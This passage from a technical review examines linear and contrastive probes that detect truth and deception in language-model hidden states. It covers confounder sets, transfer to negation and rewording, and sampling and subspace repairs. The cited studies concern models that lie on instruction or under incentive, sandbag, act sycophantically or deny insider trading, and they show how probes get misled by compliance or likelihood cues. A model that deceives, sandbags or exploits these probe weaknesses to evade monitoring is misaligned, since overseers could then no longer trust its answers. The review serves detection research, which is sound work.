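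That comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of separating the two labels, because the mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also states the bit, so the mixed probes may read a stored copy of it. In another version of the game, the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In that version, a mixed probe on a Gemma-2-9B that had only been told to deceive rivals stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 at a later layer. This makes direct copying from the prompt unlikely, although reinforcement learning never produced a model that deceived reliably in this version.

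Identical labels don't necessarily make a probe follow the prescribed answer. In two other models, which had learned to give rivals one constant answer, probes fitted on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit. For Llama-3.1-8B, one probe was fitted on the prompt used for testing and another on a reference prompt. Both classified held-out ally trials perfectly under the test prompt. The difference between them showed only on rival trials, where they scored 0.080 and 0.986 respectively on the same data.

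A contrastive loss would face the same ambiguity, because it forms its pairs from the same labels.

### Role-play and three confounder sets

Role-play creates many cases of disagreement, because a model in character may assert things it denies as the ordinary assistant. Von Klinski and colleagues used 15 personas in three groups, which were real-world believers (such as a flat-earther and an astrologer), fictional characters (such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*) and historical figures (such as a medieval physician). Each persona has roughly 100 yes-no questions on which its beliefs conflict with the facts. When asked whether a film crew staged the 1969 Moon landing, the assistant answered that the landing was real, while the conspiracy theorist answered that the government had faked it.

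The prompts describe the persona but don't specify the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 drafted and revised the questions, Llama 3.3 70B filtered the answers, and the first author checked those that remained. This left 1,486 questions, each with one truthful answer and one persona answer from each of three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B), or 8,916 responses in total.

The shared-prompt test places both answers after the persona prompt, so the prompt no longer reveals the label. This should also reverse two other cues, the answer's probability and its compliance with the instructions. With its own prompt, the truthful answer is the more probable one in 83% of pairs, but after the persona prompt the model would normally give the false answer, which also complies with the instruction to play the persona.

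To find out which cues the probes follow, von Klinski and colleagues built three confounder sets:

- **Likelihood** (100 pairs). The prompt contains 16 rounds of a quiz in which false answers earn a point and true ones earn nothing. Most of the earlier answers are false, so the model expects another false one. In every pair, the false answer is the more probable.
- **Persona belief** (100 pairs). The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt leaves it free to agree or disagree with her. The true answer, 42, contradicts her belief.
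- **Compliance** (200 pairs). The prompt demands an integer in square brackets. The correct sum appears in round brackets and a wrong sum in square ones. Other items demand round brackets, so the shape of the bracket doesn't reveal the label.

They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and a new one. All are linear and differ mainly in their training data. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with the persona results averaged over the 15 personas:

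| Training data of the probe | Own prompt | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and translation statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
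| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same conversation | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
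| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On Llama, every earlier probe fails at least one confounder set. All but one score below 0.5 on compliance, most of them far below, and the exception scores 0.000 on persona belief. Scores this close to 0 are more informative than 0.5 would be. A probe trained on cities that simply didn't work on sums would score about 0.5, but these probes consistently give the higher score to the wrong sum in the right brackets.

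The results don't fully explain the failures under role-play. The probe trained on paired answers to the same conversation has one of the lowest compliance scores, 0.032, and the highest shared-prompt score of any earlier probe, 0.901. The "Did you lie?" probe does better on compliance, at 0.141, but scores only 0.328 under the shared prompt. Obeying a formatting rule and staying in character may therefore be different features for these probes.

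Not every earlier probe fails on every model. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scores at least 0.990 on all three confounder sets, but only 0.171 under the shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that this points to further cues they have not identified.

In the printed example from the likelihood set, the prompt gives the factually correct answer to each question, including the last one. A probe could therefore score 1.000 by checking whether the answer agrees with the prompt, so a high score shows only that the probe doesn't follow likelihood.

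Moving the truthful answers to a persona prompt separates them from the context in which the model wrote them, and that alone might make a probe perform worse. A control experiment by von Klinski and colleagues helps to rule out this explanation for the shared-prompt results. When they instead placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, seven of the nine earlier versions did better than under the persona prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe's score rose from 0.328 to 0.991.

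**The new probe** is a logistic regression on the hidden state of the token that closes the model's answer. Its training data cover city locations, Spanish-English translations and chemical symbols, in three equally weighted formats:

- affirmative statements
- negated statements
- yes-no questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer

In one example of the last format, the model is told to answer "No" to everything and is then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers, with "Yes" labelled true and "No" labelled false. The model gives "No" more than 99% of the probability it assigns to the two answers, so the true answer is both the less likely one and the one that disobeys the instruction.

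High scores on the likelihood and compliance sets therefore mostly confirm that the training had its intended effect. The shared-prompt result is better evidence, because the training data contain no personas, although it also rewards a probe for accepting answers that go against the system prompt. An ablation shows where the improvement came from:

| Version | Shared prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
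| Plain statements, final token of the statement | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Token that closes the turn | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Chat format added | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Questions with a demanded wrong answer added | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The added questions account for almost all of the improvement on compliance but a smaller part of the improvement under role-play, most of which came from reading a different token.

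The new probe averages at least 0.900 on all three models, with or without the shared prompt. It is less reliable for some personas. On Gemma 3, it scores only 0.693 for a British wizard from the Harry Potter world under the shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that fictional facts may become entangled with real ones because the training text describes such worlds extensively.

### When the correlation lies in the language model's own training

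Even a carefully balanced set of statements can't remove associations that the language model has already learned. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created such associations deliberately. They generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people, each with six attributes such as birth city and employer, and trained small GPT-2-like models on half of the profiles. A coefficient ρ set the probability that a person's surname determined an attribute; otherwise, the attribute was random.

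At ρ = 0, the surname gives no information about the attribute. At ρ = 0.9, at least nine in ten people with the same surname can be expected to share the attribute, so a model can answer confidently about someone it has never encountered. Several of the detectors Wang and colleagues tested, including a linear probe on hidden states, did well at ρ = 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ rose. The same happened when they took SmolLM2-1.7B, a model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on the profiles.

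Part of this decline is unavoidable. If the language model's training data contain no information about a person, the hidden states can't show whether that person is an exception to the surname pattern, so no head can separate correct guesses from wrong ones. At best, it can distinguish a guess from a recalled fact. A strong correlation makes that harder too, because the model then assigns as much confidence to its guesses as to recalled facts.

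A confounder set for this problem needs exceptions that the model has learned. Suppose a model has learned that Ivan Petrov was born in Chicago, although most people with his surname were born in Moscow. "Ivan Petrov was born in Chicago" is then true but goes against the association between surname and birthplace. Replacing Chicago with Moscow makes the sentence false but consistent with that association. A head that scores well on many such pairs is using more than the surname.

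Wang and colleagues also looked for the effect in GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They couldn't set ρ in these models, so they measured how often the entities in the question and in the model's answer occur in the same Wikipedia articles. Detection worsened as this overlap rose, and most detectors were barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap. However, correct answers also tend to share articles with their questions, so a high overlap can reflect real knowledge as well as a misleading association.

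### Transfer to negation and other logical forms

Many researchers test a head on a different dataset without building a confounder set. The most useful of these transfer tests uses negated statements, because negation changes the truth of a statement but keeps most of its words.

Poulis and colleagues found that the choice of layer largely determines the result. Their probes ranked negated city statements backwards only in early layers and correctly in the middle ones. They divided the difference between true and false statements into a part that changes sign under negation and a part that does not. At layer 7, the changing part explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the stable part about 10%. Around layer 12, each explained about a third, and in later layers the stable part dominated. A head trained on an early layer can therefore learn an association even if the same model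 represents truth more consistently a few layers later.

Transfer also depends on the language model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. The probes transferred on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B and all six for its instruction-tuned version. They conclude that the inconsistency comes from the weaker models, not the design of the probes. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient standard. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two parts about equally strong, so a later layer might have produced fewer failures.

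Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, retrained their probes on the altered statements instead of reusing probes trained on the original ones. Negation then did not hurt the performance of a nonlinear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The hidden states of negated statements thus still separate true from false, and Haller and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the trained probes. This would be consistent with the results of Bao and colleagues if the model separates true from false along different directions in affirmative and negated statements, because a probe trained only on affirmative statements would then fail on negated ones.

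More complex logical forms gave better results. Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes transferred on every topic, though on three topics they did clearly better with "and" than with "or". Bao and colleagues also report transfer to question answering, including trivia answers that the model had generated itself. By contrast, the mean shift in the pilot by Lee and colleagues scored 0.477 on generated answers. Poulis and colleagues describe the transfer to question answering as weaker than that to logical forms, and suspect this is partly because the tasks are harder.

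### Counting, rewording and other kinds of truth

Poulis and colleagues tested that suspicion with nine tasks of increasing difficulty. Some involve one or two facts about cities. Others require arithmetic with up to three operations, or counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. Probes trained on simple city statements transferred well to negations and to combinations of two facts, but poorly to the longer counting tasks.

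Training on a harder task didn't solve the problem. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the hidden states contained a usable signal that the first probe missed. For arithmetic with three operations, even a probe trained on that task reached only 0.59 with one of the prompts, so there was little signal to transfer. The harder tasks also have longer statements, and Poulis and colleagues don't rule out length as part of the cause.

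The wording around a statement can also change the direction a probe learns. In one study, probes trained on bare statements and probes trained on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" had almost perpendicular directions for simple factual tasks. A head trained on bare statements may therefore fail on the same statements in a chat.

One way to test for surface cues is to reword statements without changing their meaning. Haller and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation, reordered clauses to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They trained more than 2,000 probes on ten language models and four datasets. Before the changes, all three of their methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Azaria and Mitchell's statements. The methods separated true from false statements less well as the altered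 text became less probable under the model. Translation also reduced this separation sharply, but without making the text noticeably less probable.

The probes were retrained each time, so the result suggests that the language model itself separates true from false less clearly in unfamiliar text. It isn't evidence that a fixed probe had learned the original wording. Some alterations may also change the meaning, since a typo in a name can make the fact harder to recognise and machine translation can introduce errors. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. For the same model, dataset and kind of probe, the slope of the decline is −1.76 in one analysis and −0.53 in another, so the scaling seems to differ between the analyses.

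A researcher can test whether a trained head depends on wording by applying it unchanged to the reworded statements, then retraining it on them. If the unchanged head fails but the retrained one succeeds, the problem is what the head learned from the original statements. If both fail, the hidden states no longer separate true statements from false ones well.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of truth instead of the wording. Their statements are true by definition, observation or logic, within a work of fiction, or as a moral judgement. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on one of these five types transferred well to the others but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model changes its earlier answer to match one the user prefers. In "expectation-inverted" lying, true and false statements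 follow a prompt to pretend to be a dishonest person.

A probe trained on the expectation-inverted statements scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary types of truth. The score is low partly because Ying and colleagues count a true statement after the dishonesty prompt as a lie, since it violates what the user expects. A probe that had learned only factual truth from these reversed labels would score near 0 on ordinary statements. Reversing this probe's sign would raise its score to about 0.72, so it apparently learned a mixture of factual truth and something else.

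Von Klinski and colleagues use the opposite convention and count a true statement as truthful even when the persona would deny it. No head can satisfy both conventions on such a statement, so a researcher has to decide which one a detector should follow before interpreting its failure.

### What failed transfer means

A head that works on one dataset and fails on another may have learned a shortcut in the first. But the language model might also have several separate truth signals, with the head using one that doesn't extend to the new data. Retraining the head on the new dataset narrows the possibilities:

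| Transferred head | Retrained head | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| near 0.5 | near 0.5 | the hidden states contain little usable signal, or the labels are poor |
| near 0.5 | high | the head learned a shortcut or a separate truth signal, or several influences cancel |
| near 0 | high | a cue reversed between the datasets, or the labels have a different meaning |

The arithmetic task with three operations fits the first row, and lists of five cities nearly fit the second. The early-layer failures on negated statements fit the third row. A shortcut best explains these failures, since we know what negation reverses. Most reported failures are nearer to 0.5, and we can't identify a cause from them.

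Ying and colleagues argue that failed transfer doesn't rule out a general truth direction, because a head trained on one domain may learn a mixture of general and domain-specific signals. Their main evidence is that a single probe trained on all domains together did well on each. The argument is sound, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. Suppose that false statements are longer in one dataset and contain more hedges in another, and that neither cue is related to truth in the other dataset. A head that sums the two cues then separates true from false statements in both datasets, including held-out statements, without using truth.

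A direction that separates both expectation-inverted and ordinary statements can't represent factual truth alone, because the two sets have opposite labels for factual truth. It might instead represent whether a statement does what the context calls for, which is close to the compliance cue that misled the probes tested by von Klinski and colleagues.

Leaving one dataset out of training and testing on it is a better test, because a sum of cues specific to the training datasets shouldn't help on a dataset with different cues. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu et al., 2024) found that probes trained on one dataset transferred poorly, while training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer to new tasks. This supports a shared signal, although datasets built in similar ways can also share artefacts such as negation or length.

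The angle between two probes is weaker evidence than their transfer scores, because probes that point in very different directions can still produce similar outputs. For example, probes with weights of (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8, but their outputs have a correlation of 0.98 if the two features are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 0.1. Ying and colleagues therefore weight each direction by how much the test data vary along it. Their weighted similarity predicted transfer with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity.

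This weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe should transfer well when its scores agree with those of a probe trained on the test domain, so the result describes successful transfer more than it explains it. It still shows that nearly perpendicular directions, such as those reported by Azizian and colleagues, don't by themselves establish that a model has separate notions of truth. The poor transfer scores reported by Lee and colleagues are a stronger reason to doubt that a model has a single notion of truth.

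Ying and colleagues also removed the general directions from the hidden states and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in others. They could have found domain-specific truth signals, but dataset artefacts would produce the same pattern. A language model wrote most of the statements, which the researchers acknowledge may have introduced spurious features.

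Their intervention experiment offers some evidence that these directions aren't only artefacts. On factual questions from outside the training data, adding most of the domain-specific directions to Llama-3.1-8B's activations raised the log probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one by an average of 0.05. Adding the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the sycophancy direction lowered it even more. Testing each domain's direction on a confounder set, with the most likely artefact reversed, would show more directly whether it follows truth.

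## Removing a shortcut by changing the data or the pairs

If a confounder set shows that a head relies on a shortcut, the researcher can retrain the head so that the shortcut no longer lowers the loss. They can do this by choosing different pairs, adding more varied statements or withholding part of the hidden state.

### Choosing which statements to pair

The following eight statements combine truth, length and polarity (with or without "not") in every possible way:

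| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Short, affirmed | T1: Paris is in France | F1: Paris is in Spain |
| Short, negated | T2: Paris is not in Spain | F2: Paris is not in France |
| Long, affirmed | T3: The city of Paris is located in the country of France | F3: The city of Paris is located in the country of Spain |
| Long, negated | T4: The city of Paris is not located in the country of Spain | F4: The city of Paris is not located in the country of France |

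A random sampler draws any two statements and treats the pair as positive if the labels match:

- 12 positive pairs: T1–T2, T1–T3, T1–T4, T2–T3, T2–T4, T3–T4, and the same six combinations of F1 to F4
- 16 negative pairs: each of T1 to T4 with each of F1 to F4

A controlled sampler draws positive pairs that differ in length and polarity, and negative pairs that match in both:

- 4 positive pairs: T1–T4, T2–T3, F1–F4, F2–F3
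- 4 negative pairs: T1–F1, T2–F2, T3–F3, T4–F4

Suppose we guess a pair's type from length alone, calling it positive if both statements are short or both are long. With the random sampler, this guess is right for 12 of the 28 pairs, so length doesn't help, but only because the eight statements are balanced. If 90% of the true statements in a dataset were short and 90% of the false ones were long, the guess would be right for 82% of random pairs. With the controlled sampler, it is never right, whatever the proportions.

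A head cannot reverse a rule that is always wrong, even though the opposite rule would always be right. A head that responds only to length gives two short statements the same output, so their similarity is 1, the worst possible value for a negative pair. Under the squared cosine loss with a margin of 0.2, the best head that uses only length has a loss of 0.24 on random pairs from the unbalanced dataset. On controlled pairs its loss is 0.72, twice the 0.36 of a head that gives every pair the same similarity.

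The controlled pairs also remove close association as a shortcut. Each pair contains a statement about France and a statement about Spain, so a head that detects only whether a country is closely associated with Paris cannot distinguish positive pairs from negative ones.

However, a head could reach zero loss on these eight pairs without separating true statements from false ones. It could place T1, T4, F2 and F3 at one point and the other four statements at the opposite point, which would put "Paris is in France" beside "Paris is not in France". Adding T1–T2, T3–T4, F1–F2 and F3–F4 as positive pairs rules this out, and length still doesn't help lower the loss. Similarly, if both statements in every pair are about the same city, nothing forces the true statements about Paris and Rome to the same side, so some positive pairs should join different facts.

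Controlled sampling depends on exceptions to the shortcut. In the unbalanced dataset, every controlled pair contains one statement whose length goes against the pattern. These statements make up 10% of the data but fill half the places in the pairs, so each appears nine times as often as an ordinary statement, and a wrong label on one does correspondingly more damage. If the dataset has no exceptions, the researcher has to write some. The method also requires a loss that compares statements with each other, and Mir's loss does not compare them.

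Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues tested this kind of sampling on images in *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022). In one of their datasets, 95% of the photographs show a waterbird in front of water or a landbird in front of land. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 62.3% with the supervised contrastive loss and pairs chosen only by type of bird. It rose to 82.2% when they controlled only the positive pairs, and to 88.5% when they controlled the negative pairs too. With both controlled, average accuracy fell from 96.8% to 90.9%, as expected when the background no longer helps. They trained a whole image network and added a classification loss, so the gain may differ for a small head on fixed hidden states.

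Zhang and colleagues did not need labels for the background. They first trained an ordinary classifier, which tended to rely on the background, and used its output to guess what the background was. The guess was right for 94.7% of the bird photographs. Poor guesses reduce accuracy, though. On coloured digits, randomly replacing a quarter of the colour labels lowered worst-group accuracy from 80.6% to 53.2%.

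For a truth head, the approach assumes that the first classifier relies mainly on the shortcut. If it relies mainly on truth, its mistakes will be on obscure facts and mislabelled examples, and the sampler will emphasise those.

Two variants relax the requirements. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) clusters examples in representation space, then, for each example, draws positives from other clusters and negatives from the same one. With hidden states, such clusters might reflect topic more than the shortcut. *SpurCon* (2026), developed for medical images, keeps all positive pairs but gives the most weight to those that differ only in the misleading cue. This would suit a dataset with too few exceptions to fill every batch.

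### Training on varied styles

Adding statements in several styles is easier than matching pairs, because it doesn't require measuring the cue in each statement. Kumar (2026) tried this in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* with the Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a false answer. Linear probes on the final token separated the two sets of answers with an AUROC of at least 0.998.

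Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. The unchanged probes did much worse, averaging 0.652 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.759 for 4 billion, 0.609 for 12 billion and 0.485 for 27 billion. Kumar's explanation is that larger models follow the style instruction more faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probes had learned.

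Next, Kumar added answers in the pirate, formal, robotic and poetic styles to the training data and tested new probes on the other four styles. These are the average AUROC values on those four:

| Probe | 4 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, plain training data | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Second experiment, plain training data | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Second experiment, four styles added | 0.979 | 0.983 |

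The middle row weakens Kumar's conclusion that the collapse was an artefact of narrow training data. For the largest model, the second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and the probe trained on plain data already scored 0.921 there. The added styles account for only 0.06 of the total gain of 0.50. They may have helped indirectly, because Kumar chose the new layer during the style-varied training. The probe for the 4-billion-parameter model also improved between the experiments, and Kumar doesn't explain why.

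Even the 0.06 may not all come from variety, because adding styles also made the training set larger. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage, separated the two effects by training 640 probes on different amounts of data from 1 to 28 families of scenarios. More data raised the AUROC of every type of probe, but more families helped little when the amount of data was fixed. A fair test of style variation should therefore compare it with adding the same amount of plain data.

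In all eight styles, the false answers still follow an instruction to give a false answer, so the instruction predicts the label as well as before and a probe can use it.

Kumar's own data suggest that the probes detect the instruction rather than successful deception, and Kumar accepts this. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive still contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie. A probe for false statements should have done much worse on these failed lies, but for the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe separated honest answers from successful lies with an AUROC of 1.000 and from failed lies with 0.998. Von Klinski and colleagues' training data include extra questions that break the link between the instruction and whether the answer is true, because both the true and the false answer follow the same instruction.

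The reason for lying can also vary. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. Probes trained on instructed deception reached an AUROC of 0.918 on these answers, compared with 0.981 for probes trained on uninstructed deception. Probes trained on uninstructed deception reached 0.999 on instructed deception.

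The probes trained on instructed deception were much worse at identifying the kind of deception. They recognised 99.5% of the honest answers, but only 16% of the uninstructed fabrications and 39% of the omissions. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) likewise reports that the types of lie in the training data substantially affect what a probe detects. Varying the style of one type of lie is unlikely to make up for the missing types.

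### Paraphrases as positive pairs

Paraphrases are another way to make a head ignore wording. *Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used them to train a detector to predict whether a document supports a claim. The detector is built on DeBERTa, a language model that takes the text of the document and the claim as input. It doesn't use the hidden states of the model that wrote the claim, so the results apply to text encoders and only suggest what might work for projection heads.

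The training works as follows:

1. Translate each document and claim into French, Spanish or Chinese and back into English.
2. Use two versions of the same document and claim as a positive pair.
3. Use two claims about the same document as a negative pair if one is supported and the other isn't.
4. Train DeBERTa on these pairs with a margin loss, then add a small classifier and train both on the labels.

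The printed loss is

max(0, d⁺ − d⁻ + α)

where α is 1.5 and d⁺ and d⁻ are the cosine similarities of a positive and a negative pair. With these definitions, the sign is wrong. Suppose two paraphrases have a similarity of 0.9 and two opposing claims have a similarity of 0.1. The printed loss is then 0.9 − 0.1 + 1.5 = 2.3. If the similarities were the other way round, it would be only 0.7, so training would push paraphrases apart. The formula is correct if d is a distance, such as 1 minus the similarity. The good results suggest that the code uses the right sign, but anyone who implements the method from the paper should swap d⁺ and d⁻.

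The detector averaged an F1 of 79.1 over eleven datasets, using about 1% of the available labels. The versions below show what the pairs contributed:

| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Classifier only, no paraphrases | 76.8 |
| Paraphrases added as ordinary training examples | 77.3 |
| Random pairs | 77.4 |
| Paraphrase positives, same-document negatives | 79.1 |

The advantage of 1.7 over random pairs comes mostly from one dataset of news summaries, where F1 rose from 77.2 to 92.0. On the other ten datasets, the average advantage is 0.4. Lin and colleagues don't report results from repeated training runs, so a difference that small could be noise.

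The choice of pairs also has a weakness as a template for truth heads, because the two texts in a positive pair always make the same claim and those in a negative pair never do. With the sign corrected, an encoder that gives every text the same output has a loss of 1.5. An encoder that gives each claim a direction at right angles to all the others lowers the loss to 0.5 without distinguishing supported claims from unsupported ones. Paraphrases can therefore teach a head to ignore wording, but to learn truth the head also needs positive pairs that join different true statements.

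Generated paraphrases can also lower performance. When Lin and colleagues made paraphrases by translating only through Spanish, F1 was 72.0, compared with 76.8 without paraphrases. They suggest that Spanish is so close to English that the sentences hardly change. That would explain a small benefit, but not a drop of almost 5 points. Another possibility is that translation changed the meaning of some sentences, and Lin and colleagues leave filtering these out to future work.

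For statements about facts, the risk is greater if a language model writes the paraphrases, because it may correct "Paris is in Spain" while rewording it. It may also lengthen sentences or favour certain phrases, which reveals the label if the researcher paraphrases only one class. The researcher should therefore use the same paraphraser for both classes, repeat the text-only baseline on the new statements, and check that their labels are still correct.

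### Restricting the directions a head can use

A researcher can also keep the statements unchanged and give the head only part of each hidden state. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained linear probes on 231 role-play answers, 172 of them deceptive, and tested the probes on data from other situations, including a trader reporting on a trade made with inside information and a model deliberately doing badly on a task (sandbagging).

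They first computed the principal components of the training data, which are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the hidden states vary along them. They kept the first 100 and selected among them in three steps:

1. For each component, collect the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest.
2. Ask GPT-5-mini to describe the difference and rate from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The prompt asks for low ratings for surface cues.
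3. Repeat the rating and keep the components that get the top observed score, 6, both times. This left 19.

| Input to the probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 selected components | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labels from the test domain | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The last row is an optimistic limit, because a researcher working in a new domain has no labels from it. On a third test set, where the trader denies having used inside information, the full hidden state already scored 0.874, so there was little room for improvement.

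The 19 components with the greatest variance did much worse on both test sets in the table, so using fewer components doesn't by itself explain the improvement. Yoo and Skapars don't report a comparison with random sets of 19, which would show more directly how much the ratings contributed. They also used only one model, one layer and one training dataset.

The original probe often relied most on the wrong components. GPT-5-mini described two of the probe's strongest components as contrasting denial with admission, driven largely by words such as "No", and rated them 3 and 4. This fits the earlier two-feature example, in which the stronger cue dominated the trained direction. But the selection didn't remove all such cues. One component with the top score contrasts denying with giving details, and GPT-5-mini warned that it might only track negation.

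The restriction is easy to apply to a projection head, which is trained as before but on the hidden state's projections onto the selected components instead of its 4,096 numbers. The restriction will fail if one component contains both truth and the shortcut, because the head then can't keep one without the other.

### What balancing can miss or make worse

Most of these repairs require the researcher to identify the shortcut first. A controlled sampler requires a cue that has been measured, and style-varied training covers only the chosen styles and similar ones. Balancing one cue may also leave another in place. For example, two probes trained on both affirmed and negated statements still failed the compliance test of von Klinski and colleagues. Researchers can instead infer the shortcut from a first classifier or ask a language model to recognise it, but the result is a guess.

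Balancing one feature can also strengthen another. Suppose a dataset contains 100 true and 100 false statements:

| | Short | Long, hedged | Long, not hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| False | 20 | 40 | 40 |

Calling every short statement true and every long one false gives an accuracy of 70%. Hedging alone doesn't predict whether a statement is true, because 40 statements in each class are hedged, all of them long. To balance length, a researcher randomly keeps 20 short and 40 long statements from each class, which reduces the accuracy of length alone to 50%. But all 40 of the remaining long true statements are hedged, compared with about 20 of the 40 long false ones, so calling hedged statements true and the rest false now gives an accuracy of 67%. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, describes a similar effect during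 training, where reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others.

A stricter approach is to balance every feature at once. *Competency Problems* (2021) argues that no single feature, such as a word, should predict the label in a dataset meant to test language understanding. The eight statements about Paris meet this standard, since "France", "Spain" and "not" each appear equally often in true and false statements. The paper also shows that collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because if the process is biased at all, statistically significant correlations become more likely as the dataset grows.

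But *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) warns that too much balancing also removes useful information. In TruthfulQA, for example, removing every link between negation and truth would also hide that many questions about misconceptions should be answered "No". That loss is acceptable for a head meant to detect truth in general, but a researcher who only wants to score answers to such questions might keep the link.

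### What a report on a projection head should state

A reader needs at least the following to judge whether a head has learned more than a shortcut:

1. Who or what wrote the true and false statements, how the researchers labelled them, and how many separate facts they cover.
2. The rule for forming positive and negative pairs, and how often the two statements in each type of pair match in length, polarity and topic.
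3. The language model, the tokens and layers used, the size of the head, and any other input, such as a sentence embedding.
4. The loss with its sign, margin or temperature, and its value on training and validation data beside the value for a constant head.
5. How the researchers split the data by fact and topic, where they chose the layer and other settings, and which part of the data each table describes.
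6. AUROC on held-out data with an interval, results from several training runs, and the distribution of scores in each class.
7. The results of a regularised logistic regression on the same inputs and of text-only baselines, including length and word counts.
8. The results on at least one confounder set and its companion set, and on the model's own answers if the head is meant to monitor that model.
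9. For any repair, the shortcut it targets and the scores before and after, with the same layer and the same amount of training data.
10. The cues that the researchers considered but did not test.
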